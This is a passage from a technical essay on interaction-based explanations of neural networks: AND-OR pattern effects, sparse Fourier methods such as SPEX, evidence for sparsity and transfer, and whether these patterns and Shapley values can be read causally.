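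The simplest way past the 2ⁿ limit is to use fewer variables, by merging them or leaving some permanently visible. Zhang and colleagues call 25 image blocks intractable for one of their analyses, so they pair neighboring blocks to get 13 variables. Ren and colleagues suggest ignoring patterns between distant parts of an image. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* describes the exponential growth in computation as its main limitation and points to methods that search only for the strong patterns.

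Kang, Erginbas and colleagues developed such a method, the sparse Möbius transform. It resembles an old way of screening soldiers for syphilis, in which doctors pooled blood from many men and tested the mixture. The algorithm runs the network on a small set of masked states. From these it can compute only sums of effects, much as merging a and b earlier left us with the sum of bc and abc. Kang and colleagues choose the states so that as many sums as possible contain exactly one strong effect. For each of these sums, the algorithm uses a few more runs to identify the pattern the effect belongs to. It then subtracts that effect from the other sums that include it, which may leave another sum with only one strong effect.

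If only K effects are non-zero and none has an order above t, the number of runs grows in proportion to K · t · log n. For 100 patterns of up to five variables among 1,000, that product is about 5,000, though the true number of runs also depends on a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the non-zero effects are scattered at random among the possible patterns, and holds only as the number of variables becomes very large. K may also not be small. For three models with about 20 inputs, Kang and colleagues needed up to a few thousand effects to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly.

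Noise is a more serious problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the earlier one, reports that the sparse Möbius algorithm fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise. SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients instead. Each coefficient is an average over all the outputs, with plus and minus signs, so independent errors tend to shrink. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. With the paper's settings, about 38,000 masks are enough for 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions stopped at about 20 inputs. But SPEX assumes that a few Fourier coefficients account for most of the output and that each involves few inputs, usually fewer than five.

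*ProxySPEX* (2025) makes similar assumptions but first fits a lightweight model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from that model. An analyst can also search the fitted model for the masked state with the highest or lowest predicted output, without running the network on every state. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses tree-based proxy models to estimate the game-theoretic scores that redistribute pattern effects. It finds that existing estimators for groups of several variables are either inaccurate or too slow.

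Converting the Fourier results into AND effects, as ProxySPEX does, brings back some of the noise problem. A Fourier coefficient for five variables contributes to the AND effects of all 32 subsets of those variables. Its contribution to the effect of all five is 32 times its size, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.32. The resulting patterns also describe the fitted approximation, so exact matching no longer guarantees that they describe the network.

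### Recognizing a bad run

Many strong effects with opposite signs are a warning. Li and colleagues measure such cancellation with an offsetting ratio, which they apply to the patterns that disappear when they delete some of a network's weights. The same formula works for any set of patterns:

κ = 1 − |Σw_S| / Σ|w_S|.

The ratio κ is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For the worked example, κ is 0 with AND patterns and 1 − 6/28 ≈ 0.79 with OR patterns, which are the wrong kind for that function. In the earlier example with a badly chosen baseline, the effects were 2w, −4w, −3w and 6w, so κ was about 0.93, although a better baseline left a single pattern. A high ratio can therefore come from noise, an unsuitable baseline or the wrong kind of pattern. It can also come from real conflict in the input, since a sentence may contain strong evidence both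 for and against a prediction.

Zhang and colleagues use a different coefficient, which adds up the effects within each order before comparing them. A value of 0 means complete cancellation and 1 means none. The average was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, so substantial cancellation is normal. But this coefficient does not measure cancellation between orders. When a disturbance in the fully masked output raises all the even-order effects and lowers all the odd-order ones, the coefficient for those changes is 1, which wrongly indicates no cancellation. κ is also 1, but for κ that value correctly indicates that the changes cancel.

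If a large remainder is left after pruning, the patterns kept do not adequately explain the output, however sensible they look. For methods that use only a sample of the masked states, the analyst should measure the error on masks not used in the fit. SPEX uses 10,000 random masks per input for this. With 1,000 input variables, nearly all random masks hide between 450 and 550 of them. A good score on such masks is therefore little evidence of accuracy when only two or three words are removed from a complete text, so masks that hide only a few words are worth testing separately.

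The explanation should also stay much the same when the procedure changes slightly. An analyst can repeat the search from several initial splits, with tolerances of 1%, 2% and 5%, and compare the strongest patterns. If a pattern appears at only one tolerance, or changes from AND to OR between runs, the outputs alone do not determine it, and the analyst should not present it as something the network has learned.

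## Testing the explanation and using it to inspect networks

The full set of patterns can match any list of outputs exactly, even dice rolls, so an error near zero shows only that the program calculated correctly. Evidence for the explanation has to come from results that could have turned out differently.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless present the near-zero error as a test that their method wins. They predict each masked state by adding up a method's scores for the variables and groups still present, then average the squared errors over all the states. These are the results for a five-layer network trained on the census data, which has 12 columns:

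| Method | Scores per input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 12 | 55.6 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, up to pairs | 78 | 34.7 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, up to triples | 298 | 41.0 |
| Harsanyi dividends | 4,096 | 0.0000000000085 |

The dividends have the lowest error because there are as many of them as there are outputs, so the only error left is from rounding. The other methods use far fewer numbers and are designed to divide the complete output among variables or groups, not to predict masked states. That is probably why the Shapley–Taylor error rises when the index includes triples. A fairer test would keep only the graph's 78 strongest patterns and compare it with a model of single variables and pairs fitted to the same outputs.

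### Recovering known patterns

Nobody knows the true patterns of an ordinary network, so Ren and colleagues also use functions whose patterns they can read off the formula, such as

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆,

where each input is 0 or 1. When all the inputs are 1, the true patterns are the three products. For a function with m true patterns, they take the m patterns with the strongest effects, count those that appear in both lists and divide by the number that appear in either. With three true patterns, finding two of them and one wrong one gives 2/4 = 0.5.

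| What the methods explain | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, pairs | Shapley–Taylor, triples | Harsanyi dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Functions from an earlier paper | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR functions | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| The same with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

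The uniqueness proof guarantees the perfect score on sums of products, because such a formula is already a sum of AND patterns. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs cannot return x₃x₄x₅, so it can score at most 0.5 on the formula above.

The two trained networks provide better evidence, since they could have learned something other than the intended functions. Their outputs also contain small errors, which high-order effects amplify, but these errors did not change the ranking of the patterns. But the outputs determine the effects, so any network that learns such a function accurately will have nearly the right effects. We therefore learn little from the test about tasks not built from ANDs and ORs, such as recognizing a dog.

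### How few patterns are enough

Sparsity is better evidence, because most lists of outputs do not produce sparse effects. Suppose the 1,024 outputs for ten variables were independent random numbers. The AND formula would amplify them just as it amplifies small errors, so strong effects would be common. In several papers, a pattern counts as salient if its effect is more than 5% of the strongest effect. By that rule, roughly 600 to 700 of the 1,024 patterns would be salient.

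In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) found only about 20 to 80 salient patterns per input in networks trained on tabular data, digits, faces and 3D shapes.

In the broadest test, Zhang and colleagues explained the outputs of four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category, and of the 3D network PointNet on 100 motorbikes. They also explained language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 sentences about subjects such as global trade and public health. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient patterns, out of about 2,000 possible AND and OR patterns (about 1,000 for PointNet). Larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer salient patterns.

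With only the 100 strongest patterns and a constant, the reduced model had an R² of 0.997 across all the masked states. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that a model reproduces, so the typical error was about 5% of the outputs' spread. The reduced model replaces 1,024 numbers with about 100, and the theorem does not guarantee that this will work.

The search for the effects is designed to favor sparsity, but this explains only part of the result. Minimizing the sum of absolute effects guarantees a solution with no more non-zero effects than there are outputs to match, which still allows up to 1,024. The 2% tolerance removes more small effects, but the network itself must account for much of the remaining drop to fewer than 80 salient patterns.

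The small number of variables is a more serious limitation. Ten variables have only 55 single-variable and two-variable AND patterns, so finding 79 salient patterns may show little more than that the network mostly uses its inputs singly or in pairs, as many smooth functions do. With 30 variables there would be 465 such patterns, and a count of 79 would be much more impressive. The hand-picked phrases may also lower the count, since they merge some combinations into single variables before the analysis starts.

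Most of this evidence comes from the group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that developed the method. The best outside tests come from the University of California, Berkeley, and use much longer inputs. *ProxySPEX* explains film reviews of 256 to 512 words. Keeping only about 200 of the fitted model's Fourier coefficients predicted the network's outputs about as well as keeping all of them, although a 300-word review has 44,850 word pairs alone. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced outputs on unseen masks about 15% to 25% better than models that score words, sentences or image patches one at a time. Those single-variable models stopped improving with more data, so they were missing real joint effects.

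The Berkeley researchers also found that when a set of variables has a strong Fourier coefficient, the sets left after dropping one variable usually do too. They listed the strongest coefficients for 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each set on a list, an average of more than 80% of these smaller sets were also on it. AND patterns would produce this result, because a single AND becomes many Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of its variables. OR patterns and some other functions would produce it too, so the result is consistent with the AND-OR explanation but does not rule out others.

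In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues add a test in which they use each explanation to select parts of the input to remove, then measure how much the network's output changes. On inputs of 32 to 63 parts from two question-answering datasets, removing the parts selected using SPEX changed the output more than removing those selected using any rival method. The test intervenes on the network and does not rely on matching its outputs at random masks. An explanation that merely fitted noise would do badly on it.

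### The same patterns in other inputs and networks

Li and Zhang raise an objection to their own group's work: a pattern effect may be "just a mathematical transformation" of the outputs. If so, they argue, a pattern that is salient in one input should rarely be salient in another, because each input has so few salient patterns.

To check this, they build a "dictionary" of the patterns that are salient in the most inputs of a category, then measure what share of each input's salient patterns it contains. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 patterns usually contained more than 60% to 80% of them. Each pattern also tended to push the score in the same direction across inputs. On a scale where 0.5 means that a pattern raises the score in half of the inputs and lowers it in the rest, the average was usually above 0.8.

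Zhang and colleagues repeated the dictionary test on their annotated faces and motorbikes. For a network that detects eyeglasses, 100 patterns covered 83.0% of the salient ones in 50 photographs. For 100 motorbikes, coverage was 68.7%. Nine variables allow 1,022 non-empty AND and OR patterns, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10% of the salient ones.

These percentages are somewhat inflated because the dictionary is tested on the same inputs it was built from. Random patterns are also a weak baseline. If salient patterns tend to be small, a list of all single parts and pairs would already cover many of them, and making that list takes no knowledge of faces. The test is worth repeating on new faces with that list as the baseline.

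Patterns also recur across networks. When Li and Zhang trained two networks for the same task, between 50% and 95% of one network's salient patterns were salient in the other. The share rose as they restricted the comparison to stronger patterns. The share was below 5% for random sets of the same size, though here too random sets of equally small patterns would be a fairer comparison.

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A pattern counted as shared if it was salient and had the same sign in both models. Patterns of one or two phrases were shared most often. The comparison included only cases where both models had the same top prediction for the next token, which makes shared patterns more likely.

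The failures Li and Zhang deliberately produced are perhaps more convincing than the successes. As they gave more of the training examples random labels, the patterns became less consistent in direction and harder to cover with a dictionary. Noise in the inputs had a similar result. In both cases, the patterns' effects still added up exactly to the output. Transfer therefore measures whether the network learned regularities that hold across many inputs, which exact matching does not.

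They also simplified the task of telling birds from background by coloring all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. Patterns with several variables then made up a much smaller share of the total effect, as expected if the networks only needed the color of each patch.

The training method also affects how similar two networks' patterns are. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights. They measured similarity by adding up the smaller of the two absolute effects for every pattern and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. For five-layer networks on three datasets, the similarity was 0.25 to 0.38 after normal training and 0.47 to 0.63 after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to fool the network. The adversarially trained networks also needed fewer patterns. However, the measure ignores signs, so a pattern that raises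 one network's output and lowers the other's by the same amount counts as perfect agreement.

### Why a few patterns might be enough

A mathematical argument for sparsity must assume some property of the network, since random outputs are not sparse. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes three properties. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked states with exactly m variables present, minus the output with all variables masked.

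1. Patterns with more than M variables have no effect.
2. ū(m) never falls as m grows. On average, the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
3. Masking does not ruin the average output. For m′ below m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m). If p = 1, half the variables give at least half the output on average, and if p = 2, at least a quarter.

These averages depend on the individual effects only through A_k, the sum of all the effects of order k. A pattern of order k is on in a share (m choose k)/(n choose k) of the states with m variables present, so

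ū(m) = Σ_k A_k · (m choose k) / (n choose k).

In the worked example with three variables, the sums A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 1, 2 and 3, and the averages are 1/3, 4/3 and 6. The averages rise, but so steeply that p must be at least 3.7.

Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that under these conditions A_k grows no faster than about n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term. If the exponent stays small, this is far slower than the growth in the number of possible patterns. But a limit on the sum A_k does not limit the number of patterns with large effects, because 500 effects of 1 and 500 effects of −1 add up to zero. The proof therefore uses η_k, the share of the order-k effects that is left after positive and negative ones cancel. The absolute effects of order k add up to |A_k|/|η_k|, so at most |A_k|/(τ|η_k|) of them can be larger than a threshold τ.

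Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the condition that the average output rises and replace the other two with smoothness. The average gain from one more variable may change by at most C/n from one step to the next, where C is a constant. Their limit on the number of salient patterns is

U = M / (ηε).

Here ε is the threshold for a salient effect, and η is again the share left after cancellation, but now over all orders together. M, which earlier stood for the largest order, is now the smallest total of the absolute sums |A_k|, over AND and OR patterns, that reproduces the average outputs to within ε.

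| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The conditions limit the sum of the effects of each order | Proved |
| If cancellation is also limited, few patterns are salient | Proved |
| The average output rises as more words appear | Measured: true for 84.5% to 89.9% of 1,000 sentences, in three language models |
| The exponent p is small | Measured: about 1.1 to 1.2 on average in the same models |
| The effects do not cancel almost completely | Measured: η above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of images |

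The argument relies heavily on measured values. Calculating η requires computing all the effects first, so the formula cannot predict that a network will be sparse. The limits are also loose. If the complete output is scaled to 1, M is at least about 1. With the average η of 0.376 for language models and an ε of 0.02, U is at least 130, and for an input with an η of 0.1 it is at least 500. The 2024 paper compares its limit with actual counts for ten input words. LLaMA-7B had 50.5 salient patterns on average, against a limit of 293. That calculation set the largest order to nine, so the assumption about high orders excluded only one of the 1,024 patterns.

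Sentences that break the second condition had more salient patterns than sentences that meet it (79.7 against 50.7 for LLaMA-7B), but still not many. So the condition seems to be related to sparsity but not necessary for it.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also describe cases where sparsity fails. If the output is 1 when an odd number of variables is present and −1 when the number is even, the AND effects double in size with each variable added to the pattern. With ten variables, the pattern containing all of them has an effect of −1,024. Yet a single Fourier coefficient describes this function exactly. Sparsity therefore depends on both the network and the chosen form of description.

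### Finding wrong reasons

An explanation can be useful if it reveals that a network is right or wrong for a bad reason. Ren and colleagues studied networks that judge whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. In one sentence that a network misjudged, the words "she was" formed a pattern that counted against the sentence, although the phrase is correct. In another, "John placed" directly lowered the score, regardless of how the rest of the sentence was structured.

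These are plausible faults, but two examples are not enough to show that they occur regularly. One could test this by putting "she was" into many correct sentences, replacing it with "he was", and checking whether the scores change as expected from the explanation.

### Why small patterns look more reliable

Several studies of whole networks rely on the finding that low-order patterns, which involve few variables, generalize better. Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and trained the same kind of network on each half. They counted a pattern as generalizable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. More than 70% of the effect of single-variable patterns was generalizable, compared with 32.75% for six-variable patterns. Overall, 42.7% of positive effects and 31.6% of negative effects were generalizable. Low-order patterns dominated after 8 passes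 through the training data, while higher-order ones grew later, as the network began to overfit (memorize its training examples instead of learning what carries over to new ones).

Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, explain this by the noise in data. They break each pattern effect into terms and add random noise with standard deviation σ to the input. For the simplest term of a pattern S, the variance is

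(1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1,

where τ is here the distance that masking moves a variable. If σ is half of τ, the variance is 0.25 for one variable, about 2 for five and about 8 for ten. A network can learn a steady pattern more easily, they argue, because it pushes similar inputs in the same direction. The formula is exact for that one term. For the whole effect they rely on a rough argument about how the terms combine, but their measurements on image and table networks do show variance growing roughly exponentially with order.

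Another, less interesting explanation is that the AND formula amplifies small errors, which can produce high-order effects unrelated to learned patterns. If the errors are random, about half of these effects are positive and half negative. When added up by order, they are largest around order six because there are so many patterns of middling size. They would not reappear in another network. The studies below describe very similar effects as noise patterns. That label may be right, but the noise could come from the measurement rather than from complicated combinations the network had learned.

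### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on examples of good answers. Users and researchers disagree about how much it helps large models. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked patterns during fine-tuning in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families. The training data covered emotions in online comments, legal reasoning and general instructions.

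Zhang, Cheng and colleagues sorted the patterns into those that fine-tuning removed, kept or added. Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed patterns were mostly of high order, almost entirely canceled each other and hardly ever appeared in a different language model. The patterns that survived were mostly small, and in most cases more than half of them, measured by strength, also appeared in the other model. After the early stage, fine-tuning mainly added new high-order patterns that canceled each other, and the gap between training loss and test loss widened. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly cleans up what a model has already learned, and that developers could use the patterns to decide when to stop.

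One of their supporting tests is weaker than it looks. They predict the next token from only the preserved patterns, then from only the removed ones, and find a lower loss with the preserved ones. But the removed patterns cancel, so they add up to log odds near zero, which gives a probability near one half whatever the token is. The result therefore mostly repeats the finding that they cancel. A better test of the advice would be to stop training at the point chosen from the patterns and compare the model's accuracy on new tasks with that of models trained for longer.

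### Changes in the prompt

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* studies how the patterns change when someone rewords the text around a question without changing its meaning. The researchers gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In one example, the effect of the pattern formed by "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of the pattern formed by "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

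The second case is closer to the norm. When the new format changed a model's answer, about half of the salient patterns reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and approximate size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most patterns were unstable. The paper's sensitivity score, which runs from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal, ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. To get a score of 1.268 without any reversals, every effect would have to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5.

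Scores were lower for larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts that included a worked example. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, had higher scores than models that use all their parts for every token. Low-order patterns were the steadiest and improved most with larger models, instruction tuning and worked examples.

The researchers take the instability as a sign that the models reason unreliably even when their answers stay the same. But part of the apparent sensitivity could come from the search for AND and OR patterns, which gave Chen and colleagues quite different results on two runs with the same sentence and network. A useful control would be to repeat the search with the same prompt and measure the score. The score has some validity, since models with higher scores also changed their answers more often. The study comes from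 Tongji University, but its corresponding author also worked on the 2024 sparsity proof, so it is not a fully independent check.

The result also qualifies the evidence for transfer. A pattern that disappears when "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS" is hard to call part of a model's stable knowledge. Only a smaller set of strong patterns with few variables seems to persist across formats, inputs and networks.

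### Deleting parts of a network

Developers often prune a network, deleting some of its weights to make it smaller. Li and colleagues pruned two image classifiers step by step and recorded which patterns kept their sign and remained salient. They call patterns of up to three variables low-order.

| Weights removed (ResNet-56 / VGG-19) | Accuracy | Low-order effects kept | High-order effects kept |
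|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14.6% / 59.8% | stays at about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| Up to 39.7% / 77.4% | falls to about 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Up to 50.2% / 99.2% | stays at about 10% | 10% | 1% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. In the first phase, 96% of the removed effects canceled each other, and in the second about 75% did.

Li and colleagues then deleted single modules from a wider set of networks, bringing the study's total to eight image classifiers and four language models. Deleting a module the network could do without removed about 10% of the generalizable effects, while deleting one it needed removed about 35%. They conclude that the loss of low-order patterns that do not cancel is "the direct cause" of the drop in performance. They acknowledge that they have not proved why low-order patterns survive pruning better.

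The measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. The effects add up to the network's output, so removing effects that cancel can hardly change the output on the complete input. Any large change in that output must appear as a loss or gain of effects that do not cancel. Much of the link between patterns and accuracy therefore follows from arithmetic. Li and colleagues calculate the patterns from the same kind of outputs that determine the accuracy, so the lost patterns describe the damage in more detail but are not a separate cause of it.

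## When a pattern counts as a cause and not only a correlate

The pruning study attributed a network's loss of accuracy to the patterns that had disappeared. Before we can call a pattern a cause, we need to know what an analyst can change from outside the network. They can certainly change the input variables, so the case for causation starts with those.

### Masking as an experiment

If an analyst masks the word "easy" and the sentiment score falls, the mask caused the fall, because the rest of the input and the model's weights stayed the same. In a medical study, a difference like this might come from a hidden factor that influenced both who took the drug and who recovered. Masking rules out such a factor because the analyst picks the masks from a list. The analyst can also run the same input with and without the word, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, and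 has to compare groups.

Running all 2ⁿ masked states makes the presence of each variable uncorrelated with the presence of any other, because every combination of the other variables occurs once with it and once without it. In the earlier example with three variables, the outputs average 2.25 over the four states that contain a and 0.5 over the four that do not. The difference of 1.75 is the average effect of revealing a, and no correction for confounding is needed. Cheryl could not calculate the effect of bananas this way from her diary, because her potassium deficiency influenced when she ate them.

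### Seeing an input and setting it

The training data have no such balance. Suppose a network computes f(a, b) = a and ignores b. In the data, a and b are fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time:

| a | b | Share of the data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 |

The average output is 0.5. Half of the cases have b = 1, and nine tenths of those also have a = 1, so observing b = 1 gives us information about a and raises the expected output to 0.9. If we instead set b to 1 in every case and leave a as it was, the average stays at 0.5 because b has no effect on the output.

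The same difference affects the patterns. To explain the output for the input (1, 1), we need a value for each set of variables we keep. We can average the outputs over the cases that match the input on the kept variables, which gives a conditional expectation. Or we can set the kept variables to their values in the input and let the others vary as they do in the data, which gives an interventional expectation.

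| | none | a | b | a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Pattern effect from it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Interventional expectation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pattern effect from it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of effects match their own expectations exactly. But the conditional effects include patterns b and ab, although the network never uses b. If the coins always agreed, these two effects would be 0.5 and −0.5, and if the coins were independent, both would be zero. We could therefore change these "patterns" by collecting different data, even if the network stayed the same.

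### The dispute over conditional expectations

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined a missing input by a conditional expectation. This is hard to compute, so the SHAP software approximated it by drawing the missing values from the data independently of the kept ones. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

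Shapley values can credit an input the model doesn't use, even though one of their axioms was supposed to prevent this by giving zero to any player that never contributes. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the function that gives a value to each set of kept variables. In the coin example, that function depends on b when its values are conditional expectations.

Their experiments add less than the argument. They used linear functions and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Interventional Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on readings from smartphone sensors. But for a linear function, the interventional Shapley value equals this contribution by definition, so the comparison was almost certain to favor it.

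In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) shows that the extra credit arises because, with two correlated inputs, the conditional Shapley values are the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. In the coin example, if a influenced b, then b would add nothing once we knew a, and its score would be 0. If b influenced a, b's score would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The conditional Shapley value of b is the average of these, 0.2. Neither assumption is true of the network's inputs, since changing one doesn't change the other.

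Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the main case for the other side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the data manifold is, roughly, the set of realistic inputs). They object that setting some inputs and drawing the rest from other cases produces inputs unlike anything in training, for which the network's output may be meaningless. In one test, each data point had 20 features that were noisy readings of the same coin. In 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the coin's opposite side, and a model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation for an outlier should give those five features the five largest scores. The interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when noise was very low, and for two thirds at the highest noise level.

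Combining features from different data points itself creates outliers, which is a serious problem for explaining any model that detects unusual combinations of features. The model's outputs on the mixed inputs are still effects of interventions, but they show the effect of inserting features from another data point, not of removing the original ones.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further to stop depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the people, yet the interventional score for sex fell to zero. The two networks' conditional scores stayed similar. The zero is correct if we want to know whether changing that entry would change a prediction, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions.

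In another experiment, Frye and colleagues used a type of model called a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD, based on ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained 1,024 new forests, one for each subset of the ten answers, and measured how much each answer improved accuracy. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, so those scores are a good measure of what each answer reveals about LSD use. But if 1,024 other models give the same numbers, the numbers can hardly describe how the original forest works.

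Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a middle way, although Blöbaum and Minorics had also worked on the paper with Janzing. They accept that someone could hide a model's bias by changing how it behaves on unrealistic inputs. They still set the kept inputs, but average only over the results that fall inside a chosen set Z of realistic inputs:

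E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ].

In the coin example, all four combinations occur in the data, so the restriction excludes nothing and b still has no effect. But if the coins always agree, the combination a = 0, b = 1 is unrealistic, and excluding it raises the expected output under do(b = 1) from 0.5 to 1. The unused input again appears to have an effect, and this happens when the correlation is strongest. When two inputs always go together, we must either run the network on unrealistic inputs or accept that we cannot separate their effects.

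I think Janzing and colleagues are right about the narrow question of what causes a network's output, because a cause is something whose value we can set to change the outcome.

Ren and colleagues' method belongs in the same group, because it replaces a masked variable with a fixed baseline value, whichever variables the analyst keeps. The critics' complaint about unrealistic inputs applies to it too.

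### What the causal reading assumes

Reading pattern effects as causal takes four assumptions, and each can fail in a different way.

The analyst must be able to set each input variable without changing the others. This fails if a program computes one column of a table from another. For example, if the analyst masks a person's height before the program calculates their body mass index, both columns change, and the measured effect of height includes the effect of the index. Deleting a word instead of replacing it causes a similar problem, because every later word moves to a new position. To check, the analyst can compare the numbers that enter the network before and after masking. Only the masked variable's numbers should differ. An input can pass this check and still be unrealistic, as in Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driver's license.

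The baseline value must also represent the absence of the input. Every causal effect compares two values, here the actual one and the baseline. If the baseline is a grey square that the network reacts to, the comparison is still causal, but it measures the effect of replacing the patch with a grey square, not of removing it. The practical test is to repeat the analysis with a very different baseline.

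A third assumption is that the analyst measures the same output in every masked state. Suppose a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.9, and masking the ears changes this to 0.2, with 0.8 for "wolf". The log odds of "husky" fall from 2.2 to −1.4, a drop of 3.6. An analyst who records the log odds of whichever class comes first would see a drop of only 0.8, because they would be comparing "husky" before masking with "wolf" after it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by always measuring the correct class for images and one particular next token for text. The network must also give the same output each time it runs on the same input, which can be checked by running it twice.

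Even with a fixed class, whether two variables form a joint pattern can depend on the output scale. Suppose the log odds are 0 with both variables masked, 2 with only one present and 4 with both present. On this scale the variables contribute separately, and w_ab is zero. The corresponding probabilities for the same runs are 0.5, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give w_ab = −0.28. A claim that two variables act together should therefore specify the scale.

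Finally, the claim must be limited to this input and its masked states. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, describe a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. Winter data show no dependence, although the mechanism is the same all year. Similarly, if a neuron computes max(0, x − 5) and the baseline is 0, masking x has no effect when x = 3 but lowers the output by 3 when x = 8. An analyst can run the network on x = 8 immediately, without having to wait for new data as climate researchers do.

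A pattern effect uses only two values of each variable, so it can miss a dependence that other values would reveal. An effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a variable. Raskutti and colleagues instead measure a feature's causal relevance by the largest difference that any two of its values make to the distribution of the outcome.

### Whether a pattern can be a cause

So far, all the interventions have been on input variables. Ren and colleagues go further and call w_S the causal effect of the pattern S on the output. In their graph, the pattern has its own node C_S, with an arrow to the output. A structural causal model should let us set that node from outside and leave everything else alone.

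In the worked example, the graph's equation is

Y = C_a + 2 C_bc + 3 C_abc.

With all three variables present, the output is 6. Setting only C_abc to 0 should reduce it to 3. But C_abc is the product of X_a, X_b and X_c, so it cannot change while they stay fixed. Masking a gives 2 and masking b or c gives 1, because each mask also switches off another pattern. None of the eight masked states has an output of 3, so masking cannot test the prediction.

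We can still say what w_abc measures. Revealing a raises the output by 4 when b and c are both present, and by 1 in each of the other three situations. The pattern effect combines these four effects:

w_abc = 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3.

The effect w_S of a pattern S of k variables combines the effects of 2^(k−1) interventions on any one of its members. For a single variable this is just one intervention, so w_a is the effect of revealing a when everything else is masked. For larger patterns, w_S describes how the effect of one variable depends on the others, which is a causal quantity but not the effect of switching the pattern on. Statisticians calculate interactions in the same way when they test several treatments in every combination.

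Treating each node as a cause can also lead to predictions of impossible outputs. For the function that outputs 1 if any of three variables is present, the AND description gives the pattern ab an effect of −1. Switching off that node alone would raise the output from 1 to 2, which the function never outputs. The OR description has no such node.

### Uniqueness, sparsity and transfer

Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR patterns are only one way to describe a network, and that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the network's true function. Their paper and the earlier one by Ren and colleagues, from the same research group, still give three reasons to take the patterns seriously.

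Once we choose AND patterns, their effects are unique. Ren and colleagues also prove that these effects satisfy seven axioms from game theory. One axiom, for example, is that two variables which cooperate with all the others in the same way have equal effects. These results show that the effects aren't arbitrary once we choose AND patterns, but they give no reason to choose AND patterns in the first place. Uniqueness also doesn't make the patterns causes, just as a whole number's digits aren't causes even though it has only one decimal form and one binary form.

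Sparsity is a better reason, because a network could easily have needed hundreds of strong patterns. If a few dozen are enough, the network's behavior on the masked states is simple in a way that the AND-OR form captures. But different networks can have the same simple behavior. Let a and b be 1 when present and 0 when masked, and compare two small networks:

- The first has one hidden unit, max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs its value.
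- The second has three hidden units, (a + b)², a² and b². It subtracts the second and third from the first and halves the result.

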